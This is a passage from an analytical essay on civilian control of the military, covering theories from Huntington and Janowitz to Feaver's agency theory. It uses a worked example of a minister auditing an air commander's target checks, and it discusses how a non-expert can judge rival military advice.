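All this is consistent with Brooks's argument, but also with other explanations. Armies resisted scrutiny long before Huntington's book appeared in 1957, and commanders whose war is going badly have their own reasons for secrecy. Brooks acknowledges that Trump may have delegated so much partly to win officers' favour. The acting defence secretary who issued the memo was a civilian, so the memo is also an example of civilians keeping information from other civilians. The surveys measure attitudes but cannot establish that Huntington's ideas produced them.

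Her evidence is stronger against exempting officers from scrutiny than against letting them make decisions. Huntington's bargain tends to combine the two. A minister can let the commander choose the number of targets and still require him to record how long each check took, explain his choice and open the records to inspectors. The commander remains free to act, and the minister learns whether he should keep that freedom.

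The remaining paradox is that keeping military and political decisions separate may help an army win battles while harming the war effort. Officers who receive fewer troops than they asked for can make do without asking whether the aim is still achievable, or they can lobby for more. Either way, they can blame civilians if the war goes badly. Brooks's main example is the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, after which the American commander there described himself and his staff as "technicians". Public opinion strengthens the officers' position. In a 2013 survey, 83 per cent of American civilians agreed that a president at war should basically follow the generals' advice.

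### Officers who share civilian values

The sociologist Morris Janowitz wanted officers to notice the political side of military choices for themselves. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), he proposed that the armed forces become a constabulary force that is always ready to act, uses as little force as it can, and seeks stable international relations instead of victory. He thought nuclear weapons had made the idea of total victory obsolete. *Military professionalism and civil control* (Larson, 1974) contrasts this with Huntington's view of the profession, in which officers stand apart from society and pursue victory efficiently without regard to non-military considerations.

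Janowitz relied on education, ties to civilian life and a code of military honour to keep officers loyal. He agreed with Huntington that officers should avoid party politics, but he thought other political roles were unavoidable. A commander trained as he proposed would see that the number of targets is partly a political matter and raise it with the minister. She would not have to discover the issue herself, but she would have to understand it well enough to answer.

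Janowitz also saw the gap in skills narrowing as armies came to need engineers, technicians and managers like those in civilian organisations. The trend has continued, and *Reconsidering American Civil-Military Relations* (2020), quoted in Chiara Ruffa's review in The Strategy Bridge, predicts that expertise will increasingly be found in civilian technology laboratories. Civilians who want a second opinion on military software may then find it outside the armed forces, though an engineer who understands the software may know nothing about how a unit uses it in combat.

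The scheme's weakness is that the minister depends on her officers' conscience. Feaver criticises both Janowitz and Huntington for relying on professionalism to keep the military under civilian control. Janowitz's training gives the minister no way to detect an officer whose values differ from hers or who hides a choice he knows to be political.

It is also unclear which civilian values officers should share when civilians are divided. *Politicization of the Military* (Urben, 2025) reports that 46 per cent of US officers surveyed at the war colleges called themselves independents in 1976. By 1996 only 22 per cent did, and 74 per cent identified with a party. Officers had become more like partisan civilians but no closer to civilian society in other ways. Ruffa's review reports that the US forces remain culturally and physically isolated from the communities their members come from.

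### Civilians who keep asking questions

In *Supreme Command* (2002), Eliot Cohen, a scholar of strategy, argues that civilians should stay involved after setting the aim. He recommends an "unequal dialogue", in which politicians and officers argue bluntly and repeatedly, and the politician has the last word. He thinks civilians can raise any subject, however technical. Politicians should question officers until they understand the officers' reasons, and overrule or replace officers where necessary, though Cohen does not advise politicians to take most decisions themselves.

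He drew the idea from four wartime leaders. Abraham Lincoln read dispatches in the War Department's telegraph office during the American Civil War, and his administration sent a civilian, Charles Dana, to report from General Grant's headquarters. Georges Clemenceau, France's prime minister at the end of the First World War, visited the front often and heard his generals disagree about how to defend it. David Ben-Gurion spent weeks in 1947 questioning commanders of the Haganah, the main Jewish militia in Palestine, and concluded that it was not ready to fight regular armies.

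A civilian leader can test whether a military estimate is consistent without having a better estimate of his own. Winston Churchill's questions about a British exercise in 1941 are a clear example. The exercise assumed that Germany could land five divisions on the Norfolk coast against strong opposition and have them all in action within 48 hours. Churchill asked how many ships had carried them and what had protected the crossing. He then asked the same officers to plan a British landing of the same size in France, under similar conditions. If they thought that impossible, they would have to explain why the Germans could do it. Churchill had been an army officer and had run the navy, however, so he knew better than most politicians where to look.

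Civilians have to do the most work under Cohen's approach. The minister with the air force must learn how analysts check a target, find out how the campaign would change at 200 targets a day, and recognise an evasive reply. If she does, she may learn of the trade-off before the bombing starts.

Critics object that Cohen chose successful leaders. Four winners questioned their generals, but this proves little unless we know how many losers did too. Hitler also interfered at every level, and Huntington used him as the standard example of a politician exceeding his competence. Cohen partly answers this objection by also looking at less gifted leaders. He argues that American civilians in the Vietnam War questioned their generals' strategy too little, despite their reputation for meddling. And Hitler gave orders without tolerating argument, so he was not conducting a dialogue. This distinction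 is fair, but it is easier to draw after a war than during one, because a politician who overrules good advice may sincerely believe that he has listened to it.

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 became the test case for how much to leave to officers' judgment. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, estimated that occupying the country would take a much larger force than the Pentagon's civilian leaders planned, and they publicly disputed his figure. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2007, the political scientist Michael Desch blamed civilian interference for much of the damage to civil-military relations and called for a return to a clearer division of labour. The Ashbrook essay, by one of Desch's respondents, argues that the division was never as clear as its defenders suppose.

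The civilians' mistakes were partly political. Atkinson recounts that Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told Congress that Iraq had no history of ethnic strife like Bosnia's and that Iraqis would welcome the invading force. Troop numbers depended on those assumptions. Desch's remedy would not have corrected them, since they fell within the civilians' own field. A dialogue might have, if officers could have questioned the politicians as hard as the politicians questioned them.

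Some governments appoint retired generals to civilian posts for their military knowledge. Presidents Trump and Biden each chose a recently retired general as secretary of defense, and both times Congress had to waive a law requiring seven years out of uniform. Urben thinks such appointments weaken civilian oversight. They may also lead officers to see other ministers as unqualified. In one survey she cites, 57 per cent of service academy cadets agreed that a defence secretary should have served in uniform to be respected in the post.

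### Writing down who answers for what

Douglas Bland's theory of shared responsibility (1999) depends less on the minister's talent. In this theory, civilians keep the final authority, but they and officers are responsible for different parts of civilian control, under principles, rules and procedures that both sides accept and that vary from country to country.

In the example, a written procedure might let the commander set the number of targets but require the minister's approval whenever the time for each check falls below 20 minutes. The minister would need to know enough to choose that threshold and to notice when nobody was applying it, but she would not have to think of the right question every morning.

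The arrangement can work even under a mediocre minister, and after a disaster investigators can see who had which duty. But when two people share responsibility, each can blame the other. The commander may say that the minister approved the pace, and the minister may say that she relied on the commander's advice. Rules also cover only the choices that somebody foresaw. A minimum checking time doesn't fix an outdated database, and an analyst could spend an hour checking a target against old data and still approve a strike on a school.

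### Conditions under which control holds

Desch's main theory, in *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999), is that the strength of civilian control depends on the threats a country faces. Control is strongest when the foreign threat is high and the domestic threat is low, because a foreign enemy unites civilians, tends to bring experienced leaders to power and keeps the army focused on threats abroad. It is weakest when the threat is mainly domestic, because the army then focuses on threats at home and civilians are divided. When both threats are high or both are low, the outcome is less certain. Desch used the theory to explain why American civilian control weakened after the Cold War. An overseer can use it to predict when she will meet resistance, but not to judge whether a report is true. A serious foreign threat could even make her job harder if it makes officers more obedient and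 civilians more willing to accept secrecy.

Rebecca Schiff, another political scientist, argues that the military and civilian spheres don't have to be separate. Her concordance theory (1995) predicts that a military is unlikely to intervene in domestic politics when the military, the political elites and the citizens agree on four things: who becomes an officer, how the country decides what its forces need, how it recruits soldiers, and what style the military adopts. Israel, where most Jewish citizens serve and the army and society mix freely, is one of her main cases. The theory explains how countries with very different arrangements can all avoid coups. But people can agree to an arrangement without knowing how well it works. Few of the Americans who told pollsters that a wartime president should follow his generals could check the results of doing so.

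### Leaders who politicise the armed forces

Huntington's bargain depends on politicians leaving a neutral officer corps alone. Researchers have recently asked what officers should do when politicians want them as allies. On The International Security Podcast, Ron Krebs argues that populist leaders often venerate the military while undermining its officers' autonomy. His cases include Poland, Brazil, Turkey, India and the United States.

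Urben mainly blames American politicians of both parties for dragging the military into partisan politics, and places less blame on officers and the public. She reports that Trump dismissed 15 senior generals and admirals in the first eight months of his second term. A president may choose his commanders, but she sees no apparent reason for these dismissals except that the officers had carried out his predecessor's lawful orders. She thinks the dismissals create a loyalty test for those who remain. This comes close to what Huntington called subjective control. Pressure has also come from Congress, where Senator Tommy Tuberville blocked the promotions of more than 400 senior officers for 11 months over a Pentagon policy on travel for abortions.

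One participant in a Lawfare discussion argues that civilian control means the military must carry out policies it has advised against, with whatever aims and resources it receives. Carrie Lee replies that healthy civil-military relations involve more than civilian control. Under the strict view, generals may not choose which elected leaders to obey, but the view also resembles the habit Brooks criticises of taking what civilians provide without asking whether the aim can be achieved.

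In September 2025 Trump gave a partisan speech to hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, attacking his political rivals and speaking favourably of sending troops into American cities. The New Republic's *The Military Summit* praises the officers for sitting in silence even when he invited them to applaud. Brooks had warned in 2020 that silence can be inadequate, because the public may take it for support. She also objected to officers who comply with any request in the name of staying apolitical, and to those who quietly delay a policy or distort their advice. She wants senior officers to plan their responses in advance.

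The two views of silence are partly compatible. Refusing to applaud was probably the clearest neutral act available in the room, but months of silence about how a president uses the armed forces are harder to interpret. Still, Urben warns that attempts to push back often backfire, and a general who publicly contradicts a president can easily look like the other party's ally. Other civilians, such as legislators from the president's own party, can object without appearing to side with the other party.

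Feaver concludes that scholars should focus on strengthening the norms that let the two sides trust each other from day to day. Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, doubts that American civil-military relations have steadily declined since 2001 and finds the evidence mixed. She worries more about new technologies of coercion that do not depend on the military.

The risk of politicisation is a better argument for military autonomy than Huntington's division of expertise, but it supports only a particular kind of autonomy. Rules that stop a president from promoting officers for party loyalty protect the force from partisan capture. Overseers can still ask about operations under these rules, and the answers may be more reliable, because an officer who expects to be dismissed for bad news has a reason to report success whether or not the operation succeeded.

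## Deciding how closely to monitor

Suppose the minister lets her commander choose the number of targets, on condition that analysts spend at least 20 minutes checking each one. With ten analysts working twelve hours a day, he can strike no more than 360 targets a day. He thinks striking 1,000 a day would win the war sooner. If nobody monitors how long the checks take, he may shorten them without telling her. So after delegating the decision, the minister still has to decide how closely to monitor him.

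Agency theory deals directly with the choice of how closely to monitor the military. Feaver set it out in *Armed Servants* (2003), borrowing from economists who study how employers get work done when they can't watch it. Huntington relied on professionalism, but Feaver argues that obedience also depends on whether officers think civilians will catch and punish them.

### How agency theory works

Officers are "working" when they do what civilians want and "shirking" when they do anything else. "Shirking" is misleading because it suggests laziness. A commander who hurries the checks may be very busy, but he is still shirking because he is fighting the war his way instead of the minister's.

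*Agency Theory*, an article that applies Feaver's ideas to Africa, explains that his definition covers more than the task itself. Officers must do what civilians asked, in the way they asked, with full effort and reasonable competence. They must also leave the key decisions to civilians, let civilians choose what to delegate, and do nothing that weakens civilian authority in the long run. An air force that won a war exactly as the minister wished would still have shirked if it had leaked stories against her. Feaver accepts that shirking sometimes leads to better policy, but he still prefers "foolish working" to "enlightened shirking" because civilians have a right to be wrong.

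Officers prefer policies that do not risk their lives needlessly and that give them overwhelming superiority in battle. They also care about honour and want civilians to interfere as little as possible. The more these preferences differ from the government's, the more officers gain by shirking.

The two sides then act in turn:

1. Civilians decide how intrusively to monitor. They monitor less intrusively when monitoring is expensive, and more intrusively when they expect officers to resist.
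2. Officers work or shirk, depending on what they would gain by shirking and how likely they think detection and punishment are.
3. If officers shirk, civilians may or may not find out.
4. If civilians find out, they decide whether to punish.

Most economic models assume that an employer who catches a worker shirking always punishes him. Feaver drops that assumption because a government may be too weak to punish a popular general.

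Each side's best choice depends on the other's. If the minister never audited the checks, the commander would hurry them. If she audited them every day, he would comply, and after a year of clean audits she would wonder why she was paying for them. One way to solve this is to hold unannounced audits on randomly chosen days, so the commander cannot tell when he could hurry the checks without being caught.

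### Ways to monitor

Feaver describes six kinds of monitoring. One is to delegate less from the start, by having civilians in the ministry draw up plans or write rules of engagement. The more detail they write, the more intrusive this is. The table lists the other five from least to most intrusive.

| Device | How it works | What the minister might do |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Civilians reward good behaviour, chiefly with more autonomy | Promise fewer audits after six months of accurate records |
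| Screening and selection | Civilians choose officers who are likely to work | Appoint a commander who has reported his own mistakes |
| Fire alarms | Outsiders with an interest in the military's conduct raise problems | Act when a newspaper or a rival service complains |
| Police patrols | Civilians run regular audits, hearings and inspections, and demand reports | Examine the analysts' logs on random days |
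| Revoking authority | Civilians take back some or all of what they delegated | Approve the targets herself |

Screening addresses what economists call adverse selection. A candidate has every reason to look more diligent than he is, and the person appointing him cannot easily tell. Feaver thinks it plausible that a personality suited to the battlefield also makes an officer a difficult subordinate. Most of the other devices address moral hazard, the temptation to behave differently when nobody is watching.

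Because officers value autonomy, close monitoring is also a penalty, and civilians can offer lighter monitoring as a reward. The autonomy that Huntington would have civilians grant officers then becomes a reward that civilians can withdraw.

Intrusive monitoring can also make advice worse. Blankshain summarises Risa Brooks's study of planning for the 2003 occupation of Iraq. Civilians were clearly dominant, but they disagreed with officers over Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's plans to transform the armed forces, and they used oversight to make officers comply. The oversight gave civilians information and a clear process for making decisions, but it cut discussion short and narrowed the range of views they heard. In *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Owens (2003) defended Rumsfeld's close control of the Pentagon but reported that officers thought he wanted to surround himself with yes-men.

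### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) introduced both terms in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In a police patrol, overseers look for problems themselves. With a fire alarm, they set up procedures that let other people complain, then respond when somebody does. Critics had accused the US Congress of neglecting oversight because it did little patrolling. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress sensibly relied on fire alarms instead. Overseers on patrol spend much of their time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, while complaints show them where somebody objects, and the people who complain do most of the watching.

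This argument is weaker when applied to armed forces. A factory owner who thinks a regulator has broken its own rules knows what happened to him, can hire a lawyer and has a representative in Congress. A family whose house is bombed by a foreign air force may not know whose aircraft did it, and has no vote in the country responsible. Others have to raise the alarm, such as the think tanks, press, conscripts and rival services that Feaver mentions. A navy will readily point out the air force's failures, but it may exaggerate them when the two are competing for money.

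Fire alarms also tend to ring after the damage is done. People outside the military had never seen the outdated database entry for the school in Minab, so they could not complain about it. A routine audit comparing old entries with recent satellite images might have caught the error before the strike.

Scholars disagree about how much legislators can achieve by either method. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that expects expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, which would make delegating power the same as giving it up. Another camp sees how much oversight legislators carry out and assumes it is enough. Both views go too far, because an official who could mislead a committee may not risk it if he expects to be caught, and a committee can hold many hearings without learning anything. The minister can use both methods, letting complaints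 direct some of her audits and choosing the rest at random, so that units nobody complains about still face inspection.

### How much monitoring is enough

In a simplified version of Feaver's theory, the military complies when

**q × a × P ≥ b**

Here *q* is the detection rate, *a* is the chance that civilians punish misconduct they have detected, *P* is the size of the punishment, and *b* is what officers gain by shirking. The left side is the punishment a shirker can expect on average.

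Suppose the commander puts the gain from hurrying the checks at 10 and the likely punishment at 50, and thinks civilians punish half of the misconduct they detect. Then *a* × *P* is 25, and the detection rate has to reach 10/25, or 0.4. If an audit reveals hurried checks four times out of five, the minister has to audit on half of all days.

More audits cannot always make up for a low chance of punishment. If the chance of punishment falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the detection rate must rise to 0.8. If it falls below 0.2, the commander will hurry the checks even if the politician detects it every time. She can also lower *b*, the commander's gain from shirking, by appointing a commander who shares her caution. If he gains nothing by shirking, she doesn't need to threaten punishment, although a politician who chooses officers for their agreement with her may end up imposing a loyalty test.

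Feaver lists several punishments available to civilians: closer monitoring, budget cuts, removal from the service, military trial and informal measures ranging from a private rebuke to Stalin's purges of the 1930s. The United States can make a disgraced officer retire at a lower rank, which costs him a good deal of money. But governments often choose something milder. General Stanley McChrystal resigned in 2010 after a magazine reported that his staff had spoken disrespectfully of President Obama. He had not held four-star rank long enough to keep it in retirement under the normal rules, but the administration let him keep it, according to War on the Rocks.

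Punishing a general can also hurt the politician who does it. According to the same article, Truman's popularity suffered badly after he dismissed MacArthur, and protesters burned Truman in effigy. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares this case with that of General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who kept his post after blocking President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Bessner and Lorber chose these cases because there was little doubt that both generals had been insubordinate. Better monitoring would have made no difference in Powell's case, because everybody already knew what he was doing.

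The condition is too crude to predict what a general will do. Nobody can measure a ruined career and a faster victory on the same scale, and the military is made up of many people with different things to lose. The condition is more useful for identifying which part of an oversight system is failing.

### Misconduct and bad luck

The discussion so far has assumed that a commander who follows the rule will not be punished. In war, however, overseers sometimes punish officers who did everything properly, for example when a family moves into a building an hour after an analyst has checked it. Allowing for such mistaken punishment is an extension of Feaver's theory.

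Let *f* be the false-blame rate, the chance that overseers mistake proper conduct for misconduct. A commander who shirks can expect a punishment of *q* × *a* × *P*, but one who works can now expect *f* × *a* × *P*. Only the difference between them gives him a reason to work, so the condition becomes

**(q − f) × a × P ≥ b**

Suppose the minister judges by results and blames the commander for every day his strikes kill civilians. This happens on 40 per cent of days when the commander hurries the checks and on 20 per cent of days when he does them properly. The detection rate is still 0.4, but the false-blame rate is 0.2, so the left side is (0.4 − 0.2) × 0.5 × 50 = 5. The commander hurries because he gains 10 by doing so, which is more than 5.

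The minister might then buy better sensors and learn about more of the deaths. If both rates rise by 0.2, the left side is still 5, so the commander has no better reason to be careful. But the punishment he can expect even if he does his job properly has doubled from 5 to 10.

She might instead double the punishment to 100. That would raise the left side to 10, just enough to restore deterrence, but a careful commander would also face an expected punishment of 10. Good officers might leave, or refuse missions that the country needs. If careful and careless commanders were equally likely to be blamed, no punishment, however severe, would deter carelessness.

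Finding out why the civilians died works better. If investigators read the analysts' logs, they might cut the false-blame rate to 0.05. With the detection rate still at 0.4, the left side would rise to 8.75, which is nearly enough for the commander to comply. The logs might also reveal hurried checks on days when nobody died. If that raised the detection rate to 0.5, the left side would reach 11.25 and he would comply. The logs help because whether he followed the rule affects them much more than it affects the number of deaths.

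Dismissing every captain who runs aground can work because careful captains rarely run aground. But if careful air strikes killed civilians nearly as often as careless ones, an air force that dismissed every commander whose strikes killed civilians would mostly be punishing bad luck.

Economists have also found that added monitoring can backfire. In a model by Zhu (2019), bad signals are more likely when an agent is idle but can appear even when he works. Some extra information then makes the principal worse off, because a lack of credibility leads the two parties to agree in advance to limit punishment, and the agent makes less effort. This mechanism differs from the one in the minister's case. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* uses the Los Angeles police as its example and argues that officials under outside monitoring can become excessively worried about investigation. A commander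 may likewise turn down a justified strike for fear of an inquiry.

### The Cold War and the 1990s

Feaver began testing his theory on American history with a failed prediction by Huntington, who thought the United States could withstand the Soviet Union only if American society became more conservative and closer to the military in its values. According to Feaver, society became more individualistic, with a larger welfare state and more rights protected by the courts, and the United States still won the Cold War. Civilians had not left officers alone either, so objective control could not explain why officers mostly obeyed.

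According to Feaver, as Owens recounts his argument, officers obeyed civilians during the Cold War because they expected to be caught and punished if they didn't. The two sides wanted very different things, so officers had much to gain by shirking. But intrusive monitoring was fairly easy, and MacArthur's dismissal had made the threat of punishment believable by showing that even an unpopular president could remove a national hero.

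In the 1990s civilians still monitored intrusively, but officers shirked more, by stalling and leaking to the press. Feaver attributes this to several changes. Civilian and military leaders' preferences had moved further apart. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs more powerful, and the post had gone to Powell, who was popular and politically skilful. Clinton's uneasy relationship with the military made punishment unlikely, and the president and Congress disagreed on security policy. In terms of the condition, *b* had risen and *a* had fallen, so close monitoring was no longer enough.

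This account explains something puzzling under Huntington's theory, but the evidence for it is mostly historical interpretation. Nobody recorded how likely generals thought they were to be punished, so Feaver has to infer it from events. He also relies heavily on one dismissal in 1951 to explain the next four decades. That dismissal could have had the opposite effect, since later presidents had seen how it hurt Truman's popularity.

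It is also hard to say how intrusive monitoring was in a given period. Owens, who admires the book, reports Feaver's view that civilians monitored intrusively in the 1990s, but writes a few paragraphs later that civilians exercised practically no oversight of the military in the Clinton years. To test the theory fairly, researchers therefore need to choose a measure of intrusiveness before they look at how officers behaved.

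### Civilians who are undecided or divided

Shirking means departing from what civilian leaders want, but the minister may not know how much speed she would give up to spare noncombatants. If the commander strikes 1,000 targets and the newspapers report many dead children, she may sincerely believe that she always wanted caution, and blame him for ignoring a wish she never expressed.

Under Feaver's definition of working, an officer who notices an unsettled choice should bring it to civilians, since they decide which decisions to delegate. A commander who quietly settles the trade-off himself instead of telling the minister is shirking. This is a good rule when the minister wants to know about the trade-off. But some politicians prefer vague instructions, because they can claim the credit for a success and blame the officers for a failure. An overseer who reviews a strike should therefore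 establish what the instructions were at the time and whether anybody asked for clearer ones.

Feaver's model is simplest when one civilian executive monitors the military, but officers often answer to several civilians who disagree. The political scientist Deborah Avant compared the United States and Britain and found that divisions within the civilian government can make armed forces less responsive to civilian pressure to adapt. She argues in a separate study that officers push back harder over missions when civilian officials disagree about policy goals. Blankshain, who summarises both studies, also cites Jim Golby's finding that the US Senate uses its confirmation power to shape the senior ranks. Presidents of both parties are more likely to appoint officers whose ideology is close to their own when their party controls the Senate.

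Agency theory can accommodate some of this. A general with friends in Congress is harder to punish, which lowers *a*, and Feaver counts disagreement between the branches among the causes of the trouble in the 1990s. But divisions among civilians also make it unclear what counts as shirking. An officer who gives a committee figures that the president would rather keep quiet is working for one principal and shirking for the other. Agency theory can't settle whether the committee is entitled to the figures, though the law may.

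The civilians inside a defence ministry may also have aims of their own. Alves Pimenta (2023), in *How Do We Watch the Watchers?*, argues that they are a second agent alongside the military, whereas Feaver treats them as extensions of the principal. Alves Pimenta compared three countries using archives and interviews. In Brazil, which created its defence ministry in 1999, the military dominates the ministry and its civilians have little autonomy. In France and the United States he found a more even balance, which he thinks produces more varied views and better policy. The claim about better policy is tentative because it rests on only three cases. But a minister who relies on her civil servants to audit the air force should know whether they can safely bring her bad news about it.

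### Obedience without fear

Many officers would say that they obey out of duty and rarely think about punishment. Feaver accounts for this by including honour among the things officers want. An officer who would be ashamed to deceive the minister gains less by doing so, which lowers *b*.

Feaver's own account of punishment raises a harder objection. A government has no second, stronger army to arrest the first, so civilians can punish officers only if officers are willing to accept it. Feaver concedes that this willingness is a norm, found in the United States and other advanced democracies but not everywhere. The fear of punishment therefore depends on a sense of duty that has some other source.

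His theory is still useful if norms explain why officers accept punishment at all, while monitoring and politics explain why they push harder at some times than at others. Professional norms usually change slowly, so they alone probably don't explain a sudden rise in friction in the 1990s. Blankshain reports that Lindsay Cohn combines both kinds of explanation. Cohn expects control to be strongest where officers believe in subordination, civilians are competent in defence policy, the two sides want similar things, and institutions exist to support civilian authority and to monitor and punish. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each service to agency theory. If services differ in culture, the same audit could have different effects in an army and a navy.

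Monitoring might also damage the sense of duty it is meant to support. An officer who would have been honest without it may resent being treated as a suspect and do no more than the rules require. Economists call this crowding out. Dickinson and Villeval (2004), in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, tested the idea in a laboratory where people did a real task for others who could monitor them. Most of those doing the task worked harder when monitored, as agency theory predicts. This is mildly reassuring, but the result may not apply to officers who have spent twenty years in an institution that teaches honour and sacrifice.

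Where officers do not accept civilian authority, Feaver doubts that his theory applies without significant changes. *Agency Theory* is more optimistic, because other countries can sometimes punish the military. In 1998 southern African states intervened in Lesotho in response to a suspected coup, and the African Union excluded Mauritania after its coup in 2005. Neighbours could also expel the offending army's officers from their military colleges. But the exclusion did not reverse the Mauritanian coup, and punishing coups does little to help a minister find out whether her air force checks its targets.

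### When monitoring gets cheaper

Cameras, data links and automatic logs let civilians follow an operation in detail from far away. The minister no longer has to send an auditor if software records how long an analyst had each target open. In the condition, *q* rises at little expense, so shirking should become rarer.

Officers may respond by bargaining instead. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that tacit bargaining over how many resources the president commits to a crisis should become more common as officers see their autonomy disappearing. Their comparison of limited uses of force from different technological eras is suggestive, but those eras also differed in their presidents, enemies and public opinion, so it cannot isolate the effect of technology.

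The commander in the example knows that hurried checks would now show up in the logs, so he tells the minister before the campaign that he can strike 1,000 targets a day and follow her rule, but only with 28 analysts instead of ten. His arithmetic is right, since 1,000 checks of 20 minutes take 28 people a little under twelve hours. But she cannot tell from the logs whether the war requires 1,000 strikes a day or he chose that figure to get more staff.

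## Judging military advice without being a soldier

The minister can audit the commander's logs but not his claim that the war requires 1,000 strikes a day. Suppose a retired air force general tells her that 300 a day would be enough. Both men have planned air campaigns and she has not. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asks what a novice can reasonably do in this position. His novice has no opinions on the subject, or none she trusts enough to settle the dispute herself. Goldman argues that she can still find evidence about which expert has the better reasons, even if she cannot assess the reasons themselves. He therefore rejects Hardwig's view that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind. He lists five sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

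### Arguments and agreement

The commander may tell the minister that the enemy can repair a radar site in 36 hours. She cannot check this. Goldman calls such statements esoteric. But the commander may also say that the campaign has to end before a neighbouring country withdraws permission to use its airfields, and the minister probably knows more about that than he does. Military arguments often have political premises like this one, which a civilian can test directly.

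For the esoteric part, the minister can watch how the two men argue. If the general rebuts every point the commander makes, and the commander cannot rebut any of his, that is some evidence that the general knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Officers get practice at giving such answers by briefing their superiors throughout their careers, so she might do better to have both men answer each other's objections in writing.

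She could also ask more officers. How much their agreement is worth depends on how they reached it. Suppose the commander would recommend 1,000 strikes a day in 80 per cent of cases where that pace is right and in 40 per cent of cases where it is wrong. His recommendation is then twice as likely if the pace is right, so a minister who began undecided should now be about 67 per cent confident. A second officer's agreement multiplies that 2-to-1 ratio by

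**P(he agrees, given that the commander is right) ÷ P(he agrees, given that the commander is wrong)**

The figures below are invented, but the calculation is Goldman's.

| How the second officer decides | Agrees if the commander is right | Agrees if the commander is wrong | Combined ratio | Minister's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer separately | 80% | 40% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
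| Reads the commander's reasoning and looks for faults | 90% | 60% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Follows the commander | 90% | 90% | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Ten officers who take their view from the commander provide no more evidence than one who does. Officers can also rely on the same source without realizing it. Planners who relied on the main US database for the compound at Minab would all have found the same outdated entry, so their agreement would have been no more reliable than that entry.

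### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because those who award them confirm that the holder has mastered what they consider important. A general's rank shows that earlier generals approved of him. It is good evidence that he can move an army, but weaker evidence that he can predict how foreigners will react to an occupation, since most officers are promoted without having to make such predictions. When generals of equal rank disagree, their rank does not help the minister choose between them.

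An adviser's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A commander has an interest in asking for too much, because somebody else pays for aircraft he doesn't need, but he is blamed if he gets too few and loses. The retired general may have interests too, such as a job with a company that sells a rival weapon. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, suggests that novices usually face experts who may all be biased. One partial remedy is to give more weight to advice that goes against the adviser's interest, as when an admiral says that a war does not need the navy.

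A bias shared by a whole profession is harder to detect than an individual's, because consulting more of its members only produces more agreement. If officers in general prefer overwhelming superiority, as Feaver assumes, a unanimous request for more troops is weaker evidence of need than it seems.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which expert to trust. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that novices don't. Military advice is rarely tested this clearly, because a general may plan only one or two campaigns in his career and nobody carries out the rejected plan for comparison. The minister can partly make up for this by asking both men for small predictions with dates, such as how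 many missiles the enemy will launch next week if bombing continues at its present pace.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether novices reliably form better-justified beliefs by judging the experts instead of the issue. That is a fair worry about a juror who hears two expert witnesses once, but a minister deals with the same advisers for months and can see which of their predictions come true.

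### Civilians with their own analysts

Robert McNamara, who became US secretary of defense in 1961 after running the Ford Motor Company, did not want to depend on the services' arguments for their weapons. He hired civilian analysts to practise systems analysis, which compares the results and costs of different ways to reach a stated objective.

In an invented example, the air force wants a bomber that costs $60 million and carries weapons for four targets. The bomber has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack on its base and, if it survives, a 50 per cent chance of getting past enemy defences. On average it destroys one target (4 × 0.5 × 0.5), at $60 million per target. A rival missile costs $10 million and carries a weapon for one target. It has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack and, if it survives, a 50 per cent chance of working. On average it destroys 0.45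 targets (0.9 × 0.5), at about $22 million per target.

Generals may object that civilians know nothing about getting past air defences. The analysts can concede this, because the missile would still be cheaper even if every surviving bomber got through. Each bomber would then destroy two targets on average, at $30 million per target. The bomber would be cheaper only if more than two-thirds of the aircraft survived on the ground. The defence secretary can therefore set aside the argument about air defences and ask how many bombers would survive at their bases.

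The method has limits even here. Cost per target doesn't reflect the fact that a bomber, unlike a missile, can turn back after take-off. Civilian analysts also depend on the services for many of their figures. Similarly, the political scientist Barry Posen found, according to Alves Pimenta, that civilians who push for new military doctrine take their ideas from sources inside the services because they lack the expertise themselves. Still, people could agree on what a bomber was for and test much of its performance before a war.

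Progress in Vietnam was much harder to measure. Hoffman and Crowther's *Strategic Assessment and Adaptation* explains that US forces assessed their operations there with techniques from systems analysis and operations research, a related method that had proved useful in the Second World War. These techniques captured the political and social side of the war poorly. The best-known measures were the body count, or number of enemy dead, and the ratio of enemy to friendly dead.

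A body count does not show who is winning, because an enemy that loses 5,000 fighters a month and recruits 7,000 is still growing. The numbers also came from the forces whose success they measured. The US command later built a huge system to collect data from individual hamlets, but the pressure to produce favourable figures grew as critics challenged the command's strategy. McNamara's analysts could check a claim about a missile by firing one, but more hamlet data could not provide a similar check because it passed through the same command.

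Choosing better questions does not always help. General James Mattis recalled that his forces in Iraq had a checklist of 77 questions for each police station. One of the stations with the most "yes" answers joined the enemy when heavy fighting broke out. Mattis put more trust in whether people in the street looked him in the eye and shook his hand. He may have been right, but a minister in the capital can't observe those encounters herself, so she would have to rely on his word.

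### Officers who disagreed about Iraq

By 2006 the American occupation of Iraq was going badly. General George Casey, the commander there, wanted to hand security over to Iraqi forces and reduce US troop numbers. Others wanted a "surge" of additional troops to protect the people of Baghdad. President George W. Bush had to choose between plans that experienced officers supported.

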